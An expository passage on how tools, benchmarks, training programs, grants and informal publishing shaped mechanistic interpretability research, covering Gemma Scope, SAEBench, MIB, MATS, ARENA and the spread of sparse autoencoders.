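Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and her colleagues published Pythia in 2023. Pythia is a family of open language models with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Researchers can load these checkpoints to study when a circuit forms, instead of training a model themselves. Cunningham and colleagues used the 70-million-parameter Pythia model for their SAEs in 2023, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used the 160-million-parameter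 one.

Joseph Bloom wrote SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs. TransformerLens briefly had its own SAE code, but in 2024 Meyer announced in *TransformerLens 2.0* that this code had been removed and directed users to SAELens.

Training SAEs for a modern model is expensive even with the software available. In August 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that the project took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of saved activations. GPT-3's training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope needed about a hundred million times as much arithmetic as the modular-addition network. They released it because the cost was limiting research outside industry.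 Both benchmarks described below have used it.

Johnny Lin and Bloom announced Neuronpedia in March 2024, according to the bibliography of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Visitors to the site can look up a feature in a browser without running a model. It also hosts the Gemma Scope demonstration and the SAEBench results. An open-source version of circuit tracing became available in 2025, so researchers could draw attribution graphs for open models without implementing the method themselves.

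### When a library pays for itself

Suppose a project needs 20 weeks of set-up and 10 weeks of research. A library that takes 100 researcher-weeks to write cuts the set-up to 2 weeks, so each project takes 12 weeks instead of 30. By the sixth project, the library has saved 108 researcher-weeks in total, more than it took to write.

| Projects | Total weeks without the library | Total weeks with it, including writing it | Average per project with it |
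|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 112 | 112 |
| 5 | 150 | 160 | 32 |
| 6 | 180 | 172 | 28.7 |
| 20 | 600 | 340 | 17 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 1,300 | 13 |

This is a true source of increasing returns. Once the library exists, each additional project takes 12 weeks of work, while the average project, including its share of the work on the library, has taken longer. At six projects the average is 28.7 weeks, so the elasticity of output with respect to work is 28.7/12, or about 2.4. It falls to 1.4 at 20 projects and 1.08 at 100.

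The gain levels off because the average time per project can't drop below 12 weeks. However large the field becomes, this library can't raise output per researcher to more than 2.5 times its original level. A second library that also took 100 weeks to build and cut the remaining set-up from 2 weeks to 1 would break even after 100 projects.

In Jones's production function, the library belongs to the accumulated stock of knowledge, so newcomers can benefit from it even if its writers have left. The field's size also matters, because writing the library is not worthwhile if the field will only ever run four projects.

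Real set-up times are unknown. The three lines of code that NNsight saves would not have taken 18 weeks to write, and the larger savings probably come from running big models and training SAEs. The arithmetic also fits Gemma Scope poorly, because most of its users could never have paid to train its SAEs themselves. Without it, they would have chosen a different project instead of spending longer on the same one.

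### Benchmarks

A library makes experiments easier to run, but it doesn't show which of two methods works better. Researchers who proposed a new method often tested it with their own measure, which made results hard to compare. A benchmark fixes the models, data and scoring in advance.

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, runs eight tests on an SAE from a single script.

| Test | What it measures |
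|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature and then predict where it is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features are enough to detect a known concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature fails because a narrower one has taken over some of its cases |
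| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology and leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting features for gender stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the features for one class damages only the detector for that class |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |

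Loss recovered, for example, is

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal loss, H₀ its loss when the layer's activations are set to zero, and H* its loss with the SAE's reconstruction. If these are 3.0, 9.0 and 3.3, the SAE scores 0.95.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same two models and released them. Most earlier work had judged designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. On that measure, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes, scored slightly worse than other designs. They did substantially better on tests of whether an SAE separates concepts, so anyone using only the older measure would have overlooked a promising design.

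The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits and concepts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, score a circuit C in a network N by its faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for an altered input, and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A circuit that behaves like the whole model scores 1. Since a method can always do better by including more of the network, Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot f against size. The area under this curve is larger for methods that find the components that help the model. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the model's behaviour, so lower is better. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small,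 random circuits score 0.75 on this second measure and the method with the best overall results scores 0.03.

MIB's other track tests whether a method has found where a model stores a concept. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 may represent the carried 1 somewhere. The evaluators take the features that the method identified as holding the carried 1 and replace their values with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method found the right features, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

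Researchers can practise on public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set that includes, for example, names absent from the public sentences. Methods tuned to familiar tasks may not work on others, so Mueller and colleagues also included two tasks that few or no mechanistic studies had examined.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that MIB's first organised competition drew only four teams, with ten methods in total. But the entries built directly on existing methods. One team averaged the scores of three methods that MIB had already tested and a fourth from another paper. On the indirect-object task in Qwen 2.5, this raised the first of MIB's two measures to 1.88, from 1.63 for the best earlier methods. BlackboxNLP is the NLP researchers' own workshop, so the two communities now shared a test as well as models.

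A benchmark can also mislead everyone who uses it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. When 500 features were deleted, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

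The other tests were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin trained four similar versions of the Matryoshka design three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions. On several of the other scores, a different version came out best in each round of training. A researcher who ran those tests once could have adopted a change that did nothing, and later researchers might have built on it. The most reliable test was a newer form of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin had helped create SAEBench, and the audit relied partly on a Gemma Scope SAE, so the shared components also made the correction easier.

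### The cost of upkeep

The hypothetical library needed no work after its first 100 weeks, but real libraries need maintenance. If this one took 50 weeks a year to maintain, the field would have to run three projects a year just to offset that time.

Joseph Bloom, Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson have each been TransformerLens's main maintainer since Nanda. Meyer started part-time in April 2024 and merged about 30 contributions in his first month, many of which had waited a long time for a reply. He and Larson are software engineers by background, and a field of ten people would struggle to support such specialists.

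Maintenance work also grew with the number of models, because someone had to rewrite each new design inside the library. Missing models were one of the most common complaints Meyer heard. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, admits that support for new ones "lagged behind the field". The version he released in April 2026 wraps the original models, much as NNsight does. It supports 48 architectures, up from roughly two dozen model families at the 2.0 release. Larson is also building a tool that uses Claude to draft the code for new ones.

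A library that wraps existing models depends on other people's code. Most open models run on software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes an update to this software that changed the format in which Llama and Qwen layers return their activations. Many interpretability experiments kept running with errors that nobody noticed at first. Dumas's library, which lets NNsight users refer to the parts of every model by the same names, tests each model as it loads, and these tests caught the change on the first day.

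Researchers also duplicate tools. *Penzai + Treescope* (2024) compares the libraries TransformerLens, NNsight and pyvene, and notes that each has its own conventions for finding an activation. Researchers who switch between them therefore lose some of the set-up time that the libraries save.

### Dependence on supported models and a few suppliers

Tools make some projects much easier than others, which can influence what people study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, although much better open models were available. They suspect that engineering obstacles are part of the reason. They have an interest in this explanation because they built NNsight to remove such obstacles. A small model is also sometimes the right choice.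 Still, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) also lists work on a broader range of models among the field's unsolved problems.

Unusual types of model are harder to study with the standard tools. A reward model, which developers use to train other models, gives an answer a single score instead of predicting the next token. TransformerLens is designed for models that score every token in the vocabulary, so the library described in *reward-lens* (2026) needed its own hooks, built on top of Hugging Face's software.

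Even in work on ordinary language models, researchers have concentrated on a few models and layers. Gemma Scope offers its widest choice of dictionary sizes for layer 12 of the smallest Gemma 2 model. Karvonen and colleagues trained their Gemma SAEs on the same layer, and so did Chanin. This makes their results easy to compare, but the SAE design that works best there may not work best in other layers or models.

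The trained components come from very few suppliers. Lieberum and colleagues note that some earlier SAEs for large models were of little use to outsiders because the models were proprietary. There are alternatives to Gemma Scope, such as Llama Scope, which Mueller and colleagues also used. But producing a complete set for a capable model takes an organisation with the computing power and a reason to give the results away. Gemma Scope's open licence lets people keep using the files, though they fit only the Gemma 2 models of 2024. Researchers who wanted SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 family depended largely on Google, which released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 covers the whole family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

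## Training programs and research grants

A newcomer can run an interpretability experiment in an afternoon with a small model and a free library, but learning which experiments are worth running and when to believe the results takes much longer. By 2025 newcomers could follow an established path of free guides, a taught course and a few months of research under a mentor. Philanthropists paid for much of this training.

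### Guides and open problems

Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, wrote much of what newcomers read first. He advises them to spend at most a month on the basics, such as coding a small transformer and using activation patching, probes and someone else's sparse autoencoder, and then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, he recommends working in sprints of one to two weeks and continuing only the projects that go well. On this schedule, newcomers start their first sprint after about two months.

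Nanda considers the field unusually easy to learn alone. Coming up with good research ideas is one of the slowest skills to learn, though, so beginners need to borrow ideas from others. In December 2022 he published a list of 200 open problems, and he also encourages beginners to extend an existing paper. A long list also reduces duplicated work. If a hundred researchers each pick one problem at random, they cover about 79 problems from a list of 200, compared with about 43 from a list of 50.

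Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides often begin their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. Readers who start there miss earlier NLP work on probes, including the finding that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Such guides get people started sooner, but some readers will repeat old mistakes and lose the time they saved.

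### Courses

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London program that teaches engineering skills for AI safety research. Its latest round ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spent one week each on mechanistic interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), evaluating language models and, finally, their own projects. They work mostly in pairs on coding exercises. The interpretability exercises cover induction heads, the indirect-object circuit, superposition, SAEs and attribution graphs, so participants now learn through coursework results that were new between 2021 and 2025.

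Nine of the 26 participants named interpretability as their favourite part, more than any other topic, although some got through only about half of the material in the interpretability week. On average, participants thought they would have needed 2.4 weeks to learn that week's content on their own, and 9.6 weeks for the whole course. If they are right, the five-week course saved them a total of about 120 weeks of study, before subtracting staff time. These are guesses by people who had just enjoyed the course. One participant thought ARENA's main benefit was structure and motivation, and that it had not taught the material much faster.

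ARENA reports that about 280 people applied for its autumn 2025 round and 370 for the round that began in January 2026. The latest round received 571 applications, but the number of participants has stayed between 26 and 29.

Other courses can reuse ARENA's exercises. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a part-time version for people who can't leave a job or a degree. Participants meet on Saturdays, cover about one day of ARENA's material each week and study for about three and a half more hours between sessions.

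EleutherAI ran a looser summer program, in which volunteers joined one of 12 research projects, some on mechanistic interpretability. The organisers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. They accepted 142 people, and 99 were still active at the end. Short hackathons let people try research with less commitment. ARENA included one in its 2026 course, and fellows of the MATS program organised another around Neuronpedia.

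### Research under a mentor

MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) places newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. In winter 2023–24 it accepted 63 fellows from 429 applicants. The fellows, most of them in Berkeley, did ten weeks of research on a stipend of $30 an hour, and 36 then won places in an extension of nearly four months.

The program has since become longer and more generous. For summer 2026, MATS offered 12 weeks with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, and housing, meals and travel. The stipends and computing alone would cost about $3.2 million for 120 fellows. The extension now lasts 6 to 12 months, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*.

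Nanda's group within MATS is an example of how people go from reading research to doing it. In the winter 2023–24 round, applicants spent about ten hours on a small open problem and sent him their progress. He admitted 30 of them to a remote training phase. For three weeks they watched him do research live, worked on problems together and discussed papers, including those on the indirect-object circuit and toy models of superposition. They then had two weeks to do a research project in pairs. Nanda chose ten people for the main program, mostly based on those projects.

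Interpretability of all kinds featured in 52% of the talks at the end of that round, and mechanistic interpretability in 37%. MATS thought this was too much and planned to take fewer mentors from the field and more from model evaluations and research on supervising or controlling AI systems.

| Program | What participants do | Length | Latest intake | Share on interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
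| ARENA | Coding exercises in pairs, then a project | 5 weeks | 26 finished, of 571 applicants | 1 week of 5 |
| MATS | Research with a mentor | 12 weeks, plus an extension | About 120 fellows | 37% of talks in winter 2023–24 (mechanistic only) |
| TARA | ARENA's exercises, part-time | Weekly, on Saturdays | – | Follows ARENA |
| EleutherAI | Group research projects | One summer | 99 active at the end, of 142 accepted | Some of 12 projects |

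The acceptance rate at MATS fell from 15% in winter 2023–24 to under 6% in summer 2026, as applications rose about fivefold while places only doubled. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026. With duplicates removed, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts the summer 2026 figure at 2,203 applicants, of whom 126 received an offer.

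### How fast mentors can multiply

These programs can contribute to their own growth, because some fellows publish and find jobs, and a few of those later mentor new fellows. Former fellows co-founded Apollo Research, a safety organisation that MATS now lists among the places its mentors come from. Former fellows also co-founded Timaeus and Simplex, two of the ten interpretability organisations in the 2025 staff estimates.

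A small model shows how fast this loop can run. Suppose each mentor takes f fellows a year, a share s of them become mentors d years later, and a share q of existing mentors stop each year. The number of mentors M in year t is then

M(t) = (1 − q) M(t − 1) + f s M(t − d)

If M grows by a constant factor x every year, x satisfies

x = (1 − q) + f s / x^(d − 1)

The table assumes that one mentor in ten stops each year.

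| Fellows per mentor each year | Share who become mentors | Years until they mentor | Yearly change in mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 2 | +16% |
| 6 | 10% | 2 | +35% |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | +35% |
| 3 | 10% | 4 | +12% |
| 3 | 3% | 2 | −1% |

The number of mentors grows only if f × s is larger than q, which means that the fellows taken on each year must eventually produce more new mentors than the field loses in a year. With three fellows per mentor, at least one fellow in 30 must go on to mentor. A longer delay before fellows become mentors slows the growth but can't turn it into decline.

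MATS itself grew much faster than this. It had 23 mentors in winter 2023–24 and about 100 in summer 2026, according to an unsigned analysis of admissions data from MATS (2026). That is about 80% a year. To match it with three fellows per mentor and a two-year delay, 54% of fellows would have to become mentors. Even with six fellows per mentor, the figure would be 27%. MATS therefore probably recruited most of its new mentors from companies, universities and other organisations instead of training them itself. (The 100 also include mentors in governance and other subjects, so the number for interpretability is unknown.)

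The loop is an example of recruitment feedback, and it can reduce output in the short run. In the winter 2023–24 survey by MATS, 95% of mentors said they would have had to take time from their own projects to mentor one more fellow. Far fewer mentors found that mentoring had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks.

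### Where the pipeline jams

Experienced mentors are the hardest part of the training pipeline to replace. Written exercises can serve any number of students, but fellows in the winter 2023–24 round of MATS reported an average of three hours a week of contact with their mentor (the median was two). At that average, a mentor with five fellows would spend about 15 hours a week on them. Only 7 of the 23 mentors had mentored for MATS before, so the program couldn't count on the same people coming back.

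MATS hired research managers to save mentors' time. They meet fellows every week, help them plan and tell the mentor about problems. The median mentor estimated a gain of four productive hours over the ten weeks, which is useful but small. MATS hoped that research managers would eventually let each mentor take more fellows, but the number of fellows per mentor has fallen from about 2.7 in winter 2023–24 to about 1.2 in summer 2026. The program expanded by finding more mentors.

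MATS called mentor time its limiting constraint in winter 2023–24, but funding was the tighter limit for most of that round's mentors, who got fewer fellows than they had asked for because MATS couldn't pay for more. Cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour freed enough money for about 18 more fellows. Funders can fix a shortage of money within months, but a new researcher may need several years to become a good mentor.

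A program also has some influence over what the field studies through its choice of mentors. MATS estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers at the time, compared with roughly 60 fellows in a single round, and worried that it could steer the field by accident. Nanda had much of that influence in mechanistic interpretability, since he selected 10 of the 63 fellows.

### Grants

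The largest philanthropic funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In October 2021, about two months before Anthropic published its first paper on transformer circuits, the foundation asked for research proposals on aligning deep-learning systems. It named interpretability as one of four priorities, and projects could apply for up to $1 million. In February 2025 it opened a much bigger round for technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas. Several of these areas concerned the internals of models, but the total doesn't show how much interpretability researchers received.

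The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, often to individuals. It mattered most to people who had finished a program and did not yet have a job. MATS reports that 42 fellows from its winter 2023–24 round applied to the fund to continue their projects, and 30 received grants. Public money arrived in 2024, when the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, the shared service for experiments on large models.

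| Date | Funding | arXiv interpretability papers that year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy offers up to $1 million per project | 69 |
| Early 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund supports 30 fellows | 257 |
| 2024 | National Science Foundation awards $9 million for shared infrastructure | 257 |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy plans to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety | 657 |

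The first money therefore came two or three years before the steep rise in papers, and the largest sums came after the rise had begun. The early grants fit the idea that funding helped start the growth. The 2025 round can't have caused the 2024 doubling, but the doubling probably contributed to the 2025 round, since funders tend to back fields that already look promising.

Trainees plausibly take time to publish. In a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 20 respondents from the summer 2023 round, the winter 2023–24 round and the winter round's extension had published something since the program, compared with 12 of the 33 from the summer 2025 round and its extension. The groups are small and the respondents volunteered, but a lag of a year or more would help explain why so many papers appeared in 2024 and 2025.

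Direct funding nevertheless reached only a minority of the people who published. Of the 2,328 AI safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute, another funder of AI safety research. MATS was the lead organisation on 48 papers, more than any other organisation. Even if the true numbers were double, most papers would have had no such support. Philanthropists may have helped the other researchers indirectly by paying people who wrote exercises and shared their methods.

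Money may also explain some of the relabeling that inflates keyword counts. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the field's financial and social circumstances give NLP researchers a reason to adopt the mechanistic label.

### Did the programs bring people in?

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. But it selected them from a large pool partly for their motivation to do this work. Without a comparison group of similar people who didn't take part, it's impossible to tell how much of this result is due to the program rather than selection.

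Job outcomes can be a misleading measure of a training program's effect, as ARENA's results show. At the end of the latest round, six participants had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the course began. In spring 2025, ARENA also found that most participants with job offers already had them when they arrived and wanted the skills for their new work. Eight of the 26 participants in the latest round were already working in AI safety or had come from another fellowship. ARENA acknowledges the timing of the offers and credits the course with two hiring processes that were still under way. It expects the course's effect to become clearer as other participants hear back from employers.

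MATS asked a better question. At the start of the winter 2023–24 round, fellows said what they would most likely have done that winter if the program had not existed:

- 24% would have done alignment research on their own.
- 13% would have done it with another mentor.
- 21% would have worked at a technology company, outside alignment.
- 13% would have taken classes.

More than a third of the 63 MATS fellows said they would have been doing alignment research anyway, though mostly without a mentor. About a third, or roughly 21, said they would have been in an ordinary technology job or in class, and the rest gave other answers. If 37% of those 21 worked on mechanistic interpretability, the same share as in the whole round, MATS brought about eight people into the field that winter who would otherwise have been doing something else.

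Eight people per round is a meaningful addition to a core community of perhaps one or two hundred, but far too few to explain a rise of several hundred papers a year. The estimate is rough. It could be too high, because some of the eight might have entered a year later without help, or too low, because some of those who would have worked alone might have given up without a mentor.

Mentors gave mixed accounts of the difference they had made. One told MATS that a project on benchmarks for interpretability would not have happened otherwise. Another guessed that without them there would "just be two fewer people doing this sort of fellowship", and added that at least one of their fellows probably had another offer.

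The stipend survey gives some evidence on whether money was necessary. Alumni would have accepted $13.50 an hour on average, less than half of what MATS later paid, and 35% would have taken part without a stipend. MATS acknowledged that the survey missed people who couldn't afford to take part, because they never became alumni. It had heard of one person who didn't apply because of the lower stipend.

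Alumni also disagreed about how the program had helped them. In the 2025 survey, 32 credited better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The analysts concluded that connections and credentials had mattered more than skills, although skills had the highest single count. Better skills help the field grow by adding to what it can do, but if the number of jobs is fixed, a stronger résumé only changes who gets them. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

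Publication records have a similar weakness. Newcomers who first publish with an experienced co-author may be more likely to stay in the field, but that could be because experienced researchers choose the most promising newcomers.

Comparing accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed a place would be much more convincing. This is feasible because luck seems to play a large part in selection near the cut-off. According to MATS, details from the application forms explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows in three earlier rounds. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did in the program. These figures cover only people who were admitted, which makes any prediction look weaker.

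For summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants as good enough to consider. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. If MATS followed both groups for a few years, it could see how many of the 63 became interpretability researchers anyway. Some of the 63 will find places in other programs, so comparing the groups would measure the effect of MATS and probably understate the value of mentoring in general.

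## Research threads, forums and workshops

A mentor can advise only a few people at a time, and most researchers in a growing field never meet most of the others. They still have to guess which methods the others will use and which results they will read and build on. A series of articles that everyone follows makes this much easier, because each reader can assume the others have read it too.

Suppose ten researchers who never speak to each other each pick one of five equally promising methods. They form 45 pairs, and a pair can compare results directly only if both members picked the same method. If they pick at random, about 9 pairs can do so. If they all read the same series of articles and each uses the method in the latest one, expecting the others to do the same, all 45 pairs can, without any instruction. But they then test only one method, which may turn out to be a bad choice, while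 random picks would cover between four and five methods on average.

### From Distill to Anthropic's own website

The Circuits thread was an experiment in publishing as well as in interpretability. Distill thought that circuits research called for short papers, each on a single circuit or a small family of features, which was an unusually narrow topic for machine learning. It planned to mix these papers with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields. Anyone could suggest an article in an open Slack channel. Earlier authors decided whether to include it, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. Newcomers who didn't know where to start could ask in the channel for a small project.

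The thread grew to nine articles, and later ones could rely on earlier ones. For example, one article sorted all the neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families, which made it easier for later articles to study single families closely, such as the curve detectors.

On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which it has since described as indefinite. Volunteers ran the journal, and several had burned out. In the early years, editors often spent 50 hours or more improving a submission, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. They also found it hard to coach authors closely and then decide whether to reject their work. Existing threads were free to continue during the hiatus, but the Circuits thread published nothing after April 2021.

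Distill's editors advised most authors to publish on their own websites. Anthropic did so that December, explaining that it would previously have submitted such interactive articles to Distill. The team no longer had to wait for outside editors, but the field lost a neutral venue. The editors, including Olah, had warned that an article on one organisation's site can look like that organisation's own, which makes outside collaborators less comfortable. Anthropic's description of its thread mentions possible collaborations with other institutions but, unlike Distill's, doesn't offer outsiders a way to propose articles.

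### Publishing before the results are finished

Anthropic's thread also included exercises, rough video talks and a description of the company's internal software. Anthropic added short updates in May 2023 and was still publishing them in June 2026. In the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, the team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's brief remarks at a lab meeting.

The January edition listed open problems for outside researchers. One was to build a toy model that demonstrably represents information without superposition, which could lead to an alternative to the superposition hypothesis. Anthropic didn't expect to work on some of the problems soon, so outsiders knew they were unlikely to duplicate its work on those. The team also summarised other groups' papers and listed new comments on its own papers.

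Mechanistic interpretability was a small enough field that researchers could reasonably expect their colleagues to read these updates. In the April 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. The team itself had 17 people, about a third of the total.

A training technique called ghost grads shows the advantages and risks of publishing this early. Some features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) go dead during training, meaning they never activate and waste computing power. In January 2024 Anthropic recommended ghost grads, an extra training term that revived dead features but roughly doubled the computation required. By March the team had changed its mind, and in April it published a new training method without ghost grads that left fewer than 1% of features dead. A journal would probably still have been reviewing the original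 claim. Anthropic added a correction to the January page, but anyone who adopted ghost grads and didn't return to the page could have kept using about twice as much computing power as necessary.

The January update also proposed the design now called a transcoder, which Dunefsky and colleagues studied in detail later that year. A preliminary idea without a proper evaluation would rarely be published in a journal, but sharing it can save another group from starting from nothing.

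### Forums, chat groups and closed meetings

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023, researchers shared most mechanistic interpretability work on blogs and forums, in Slack and Discord groups, or at invitation-only workshops, such as one at MIT in 2023. They rarely posted it on arXiv or submitted it to academic venues. This was partly deliberate, as some people concerned about AI risk argued against publication, fearing it would help developers build more dangerous systems. Others wanted more contact with academics.

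The two main forums were LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers interested in AI risk, and the Alignment Forum, a related site for more specialised work on AI alignment. Researchers could post a partial result or a replication as soon as they had written it up, and readers could question it the same day. The forums also made related work easier to find. For example, the Alignment Forum's *Transformer Circuits* page collects posts on the subject, including studies of attention heads and of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model.

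Readers reviewed forum posts after publication by voting on them. LessWrong also ran a yearly review to pick out the posts that had held up best over time. A post from 2023 became eligible only at the end of 2024, so this review came too late to help anyone who wanted to build on a post straight away.

Chat groups were faster still. A newcomer could ask an expert about a failed experiment, or join a reading group on Discord, without waiting for a paper. Closed meetings presumably let researchers discuss work they weren't ready to post, although people who weren't invited could easily miss it.

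### How sparse autoencoders spread

Work on SAEs developed across these channels. In September 2022 Elhage and colleagues suggested searching a model's activations for overlapping feature directions. Lee Sharkey and colleagues then posted an interim report about an SAE they had trained on a one-layer transformer. Anthropic credits them with focusing on this method while its own team still treated it as one of several options.

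Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith partially replicated Sharkey's results, and so did Robert Huben. Smith next tried the method on an MLP layer of a six-layer model and then on the model's residual stream. Cunningham added automated scoring of the features. In September 2023 Cunningham, Smith and Huben published a joint paper with Aidan Ewart and Sharkey, and they released their code. The paper listed affiliations with EleutherAI, MATS, Apollo Research and the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Public interim reports had therefore helped bring together a team from several organisations.

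*Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 4 October. A member of Cunningham's team then wrote *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a forum post explaining how the two projects differed.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both public | One-layer transformer trained by the team |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | MLP layer |
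| Directions for detecting a feature and rebuilding the activation | The same | Different |
| Released | Code | Browser for viewing the features |

Anthropic had invited outside researchers to comment before publication, and Neel Nanda used his comment to report a replication on another one-layer model. Many of the features he found were interpretable, so the main result held up. In his SAE, the direction used to detect a feature and the direction used to rebuild the activation had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 would mean they were identical. He took this as evidence against forcing the two to match, which Cunningham and colleagues had done and Anthropic had not. He also released two trained SAEs, a tutorial and some code he called "(very!) rough".

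The reports also let researchers compare features across models. Anthropic found features for German text and title-case words, much like ones Smith had described in a different model, and Nanda also found a title-case feature. A few matching examples are weak evidence for universality, but they took almost no effort to collect because everyone had described their features in public.

The comparison's writer believed each team was pleasantly surprised by the other's work. A commenter called it a case of multiple discovery, in which no single team was essential. If the commenter was right, losing either team would have delayed the basic method by only a few weeks, so the second team added little to the discovery itself. It did add evidence that the method worked on another kind of model and another set of activations.

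The method then spread quickly. By January 2024 Anthropic had extended it from a one-layer transformer to models with billions of parameters. That month Anthropic also highlighted a forum post in which Kissane and colleagues applied SAEs to attention layers. Some of the features they found were active when an induction head would predict a particular token. By April, Marks and colleagues had built circuits out of SAE features in Pythia-70M. Anthropic had also published its full training recipe and an analysis of how to divide computing power between larger dictionaries and longer training. Cunningham was by then contributing to Anthropic's updates.

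All of this was public before the paper by Cunningham and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of ICLR 2024, a peer-reviewed conference held that May. Researchers who waited for the proceedings would have started about eight months later.

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven follow-ups from 2024, including Gemma Scope and a set of SAEs for every layer of Llama 3 8B, which EleutherAI announced on Twitter. These two releases complemented each other because they covered different models. Work on training methods overlapped more, as several groups were trying to correct the same faults.

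Written recipes didn't remove all the difficulty for newcomers. Angsten described on the Alignment Forum how he tried to replicate *Towards Monosemanticity*. He started out expecting the features to be easy to read, and when he couldn't interpret one, he suspected poor settings or a bug in his code. Someone working beside an experienced researcher could have learned much sooner what a normal result looks like.

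Researchers kept checking the thread's articles in this way. After Anthropic published its work on attribution graphs in 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

### Lost knowledge and rediscovered results

Informal posts are easy to write but hard to find again. Lan and colleagues point out that useful replies get lost in Discord servers, that people can delete posts, and that many corrections reach only those who follow the right researchers. A newcomer may find a paper but miss the comment that explains what is wrong with it. Most forum posts also had no independent reviewers, though the dispute over the card-shuffling networks had shown that formal review did not guarantee accuracy.

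The split between communities made matters worse. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that people on the forums may have taken the absence of NLP researchers as a lack of interest. In fact, many NLP researchers didn't know that a parallel community was growing there. When mechanistic interpretability papers began to appear at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that some of the work wasn't new:

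- Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's internal representations. He objected that it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines.
- Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".
- Yoav Artzi thought that one supposedly new ability of language models was probably old, because it reminded him of an example in a 2014 paper on word meanings.
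- Tim Davidson watched the community rediscover in 2024 that networks can arrange information along loops and other curved shapes. He recommended existing research that would let people "skip some steps".

SAEs had a precedent too. Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2018, five years before the two papers on language models. Anthropic cited that work, but some of the debate about SAEs repeated earlier arguments about probes. In 2024 researchers called for experiments to check that a model uses the features an SAE finds. NLP researchers had been running similar checks on probes since 2018.

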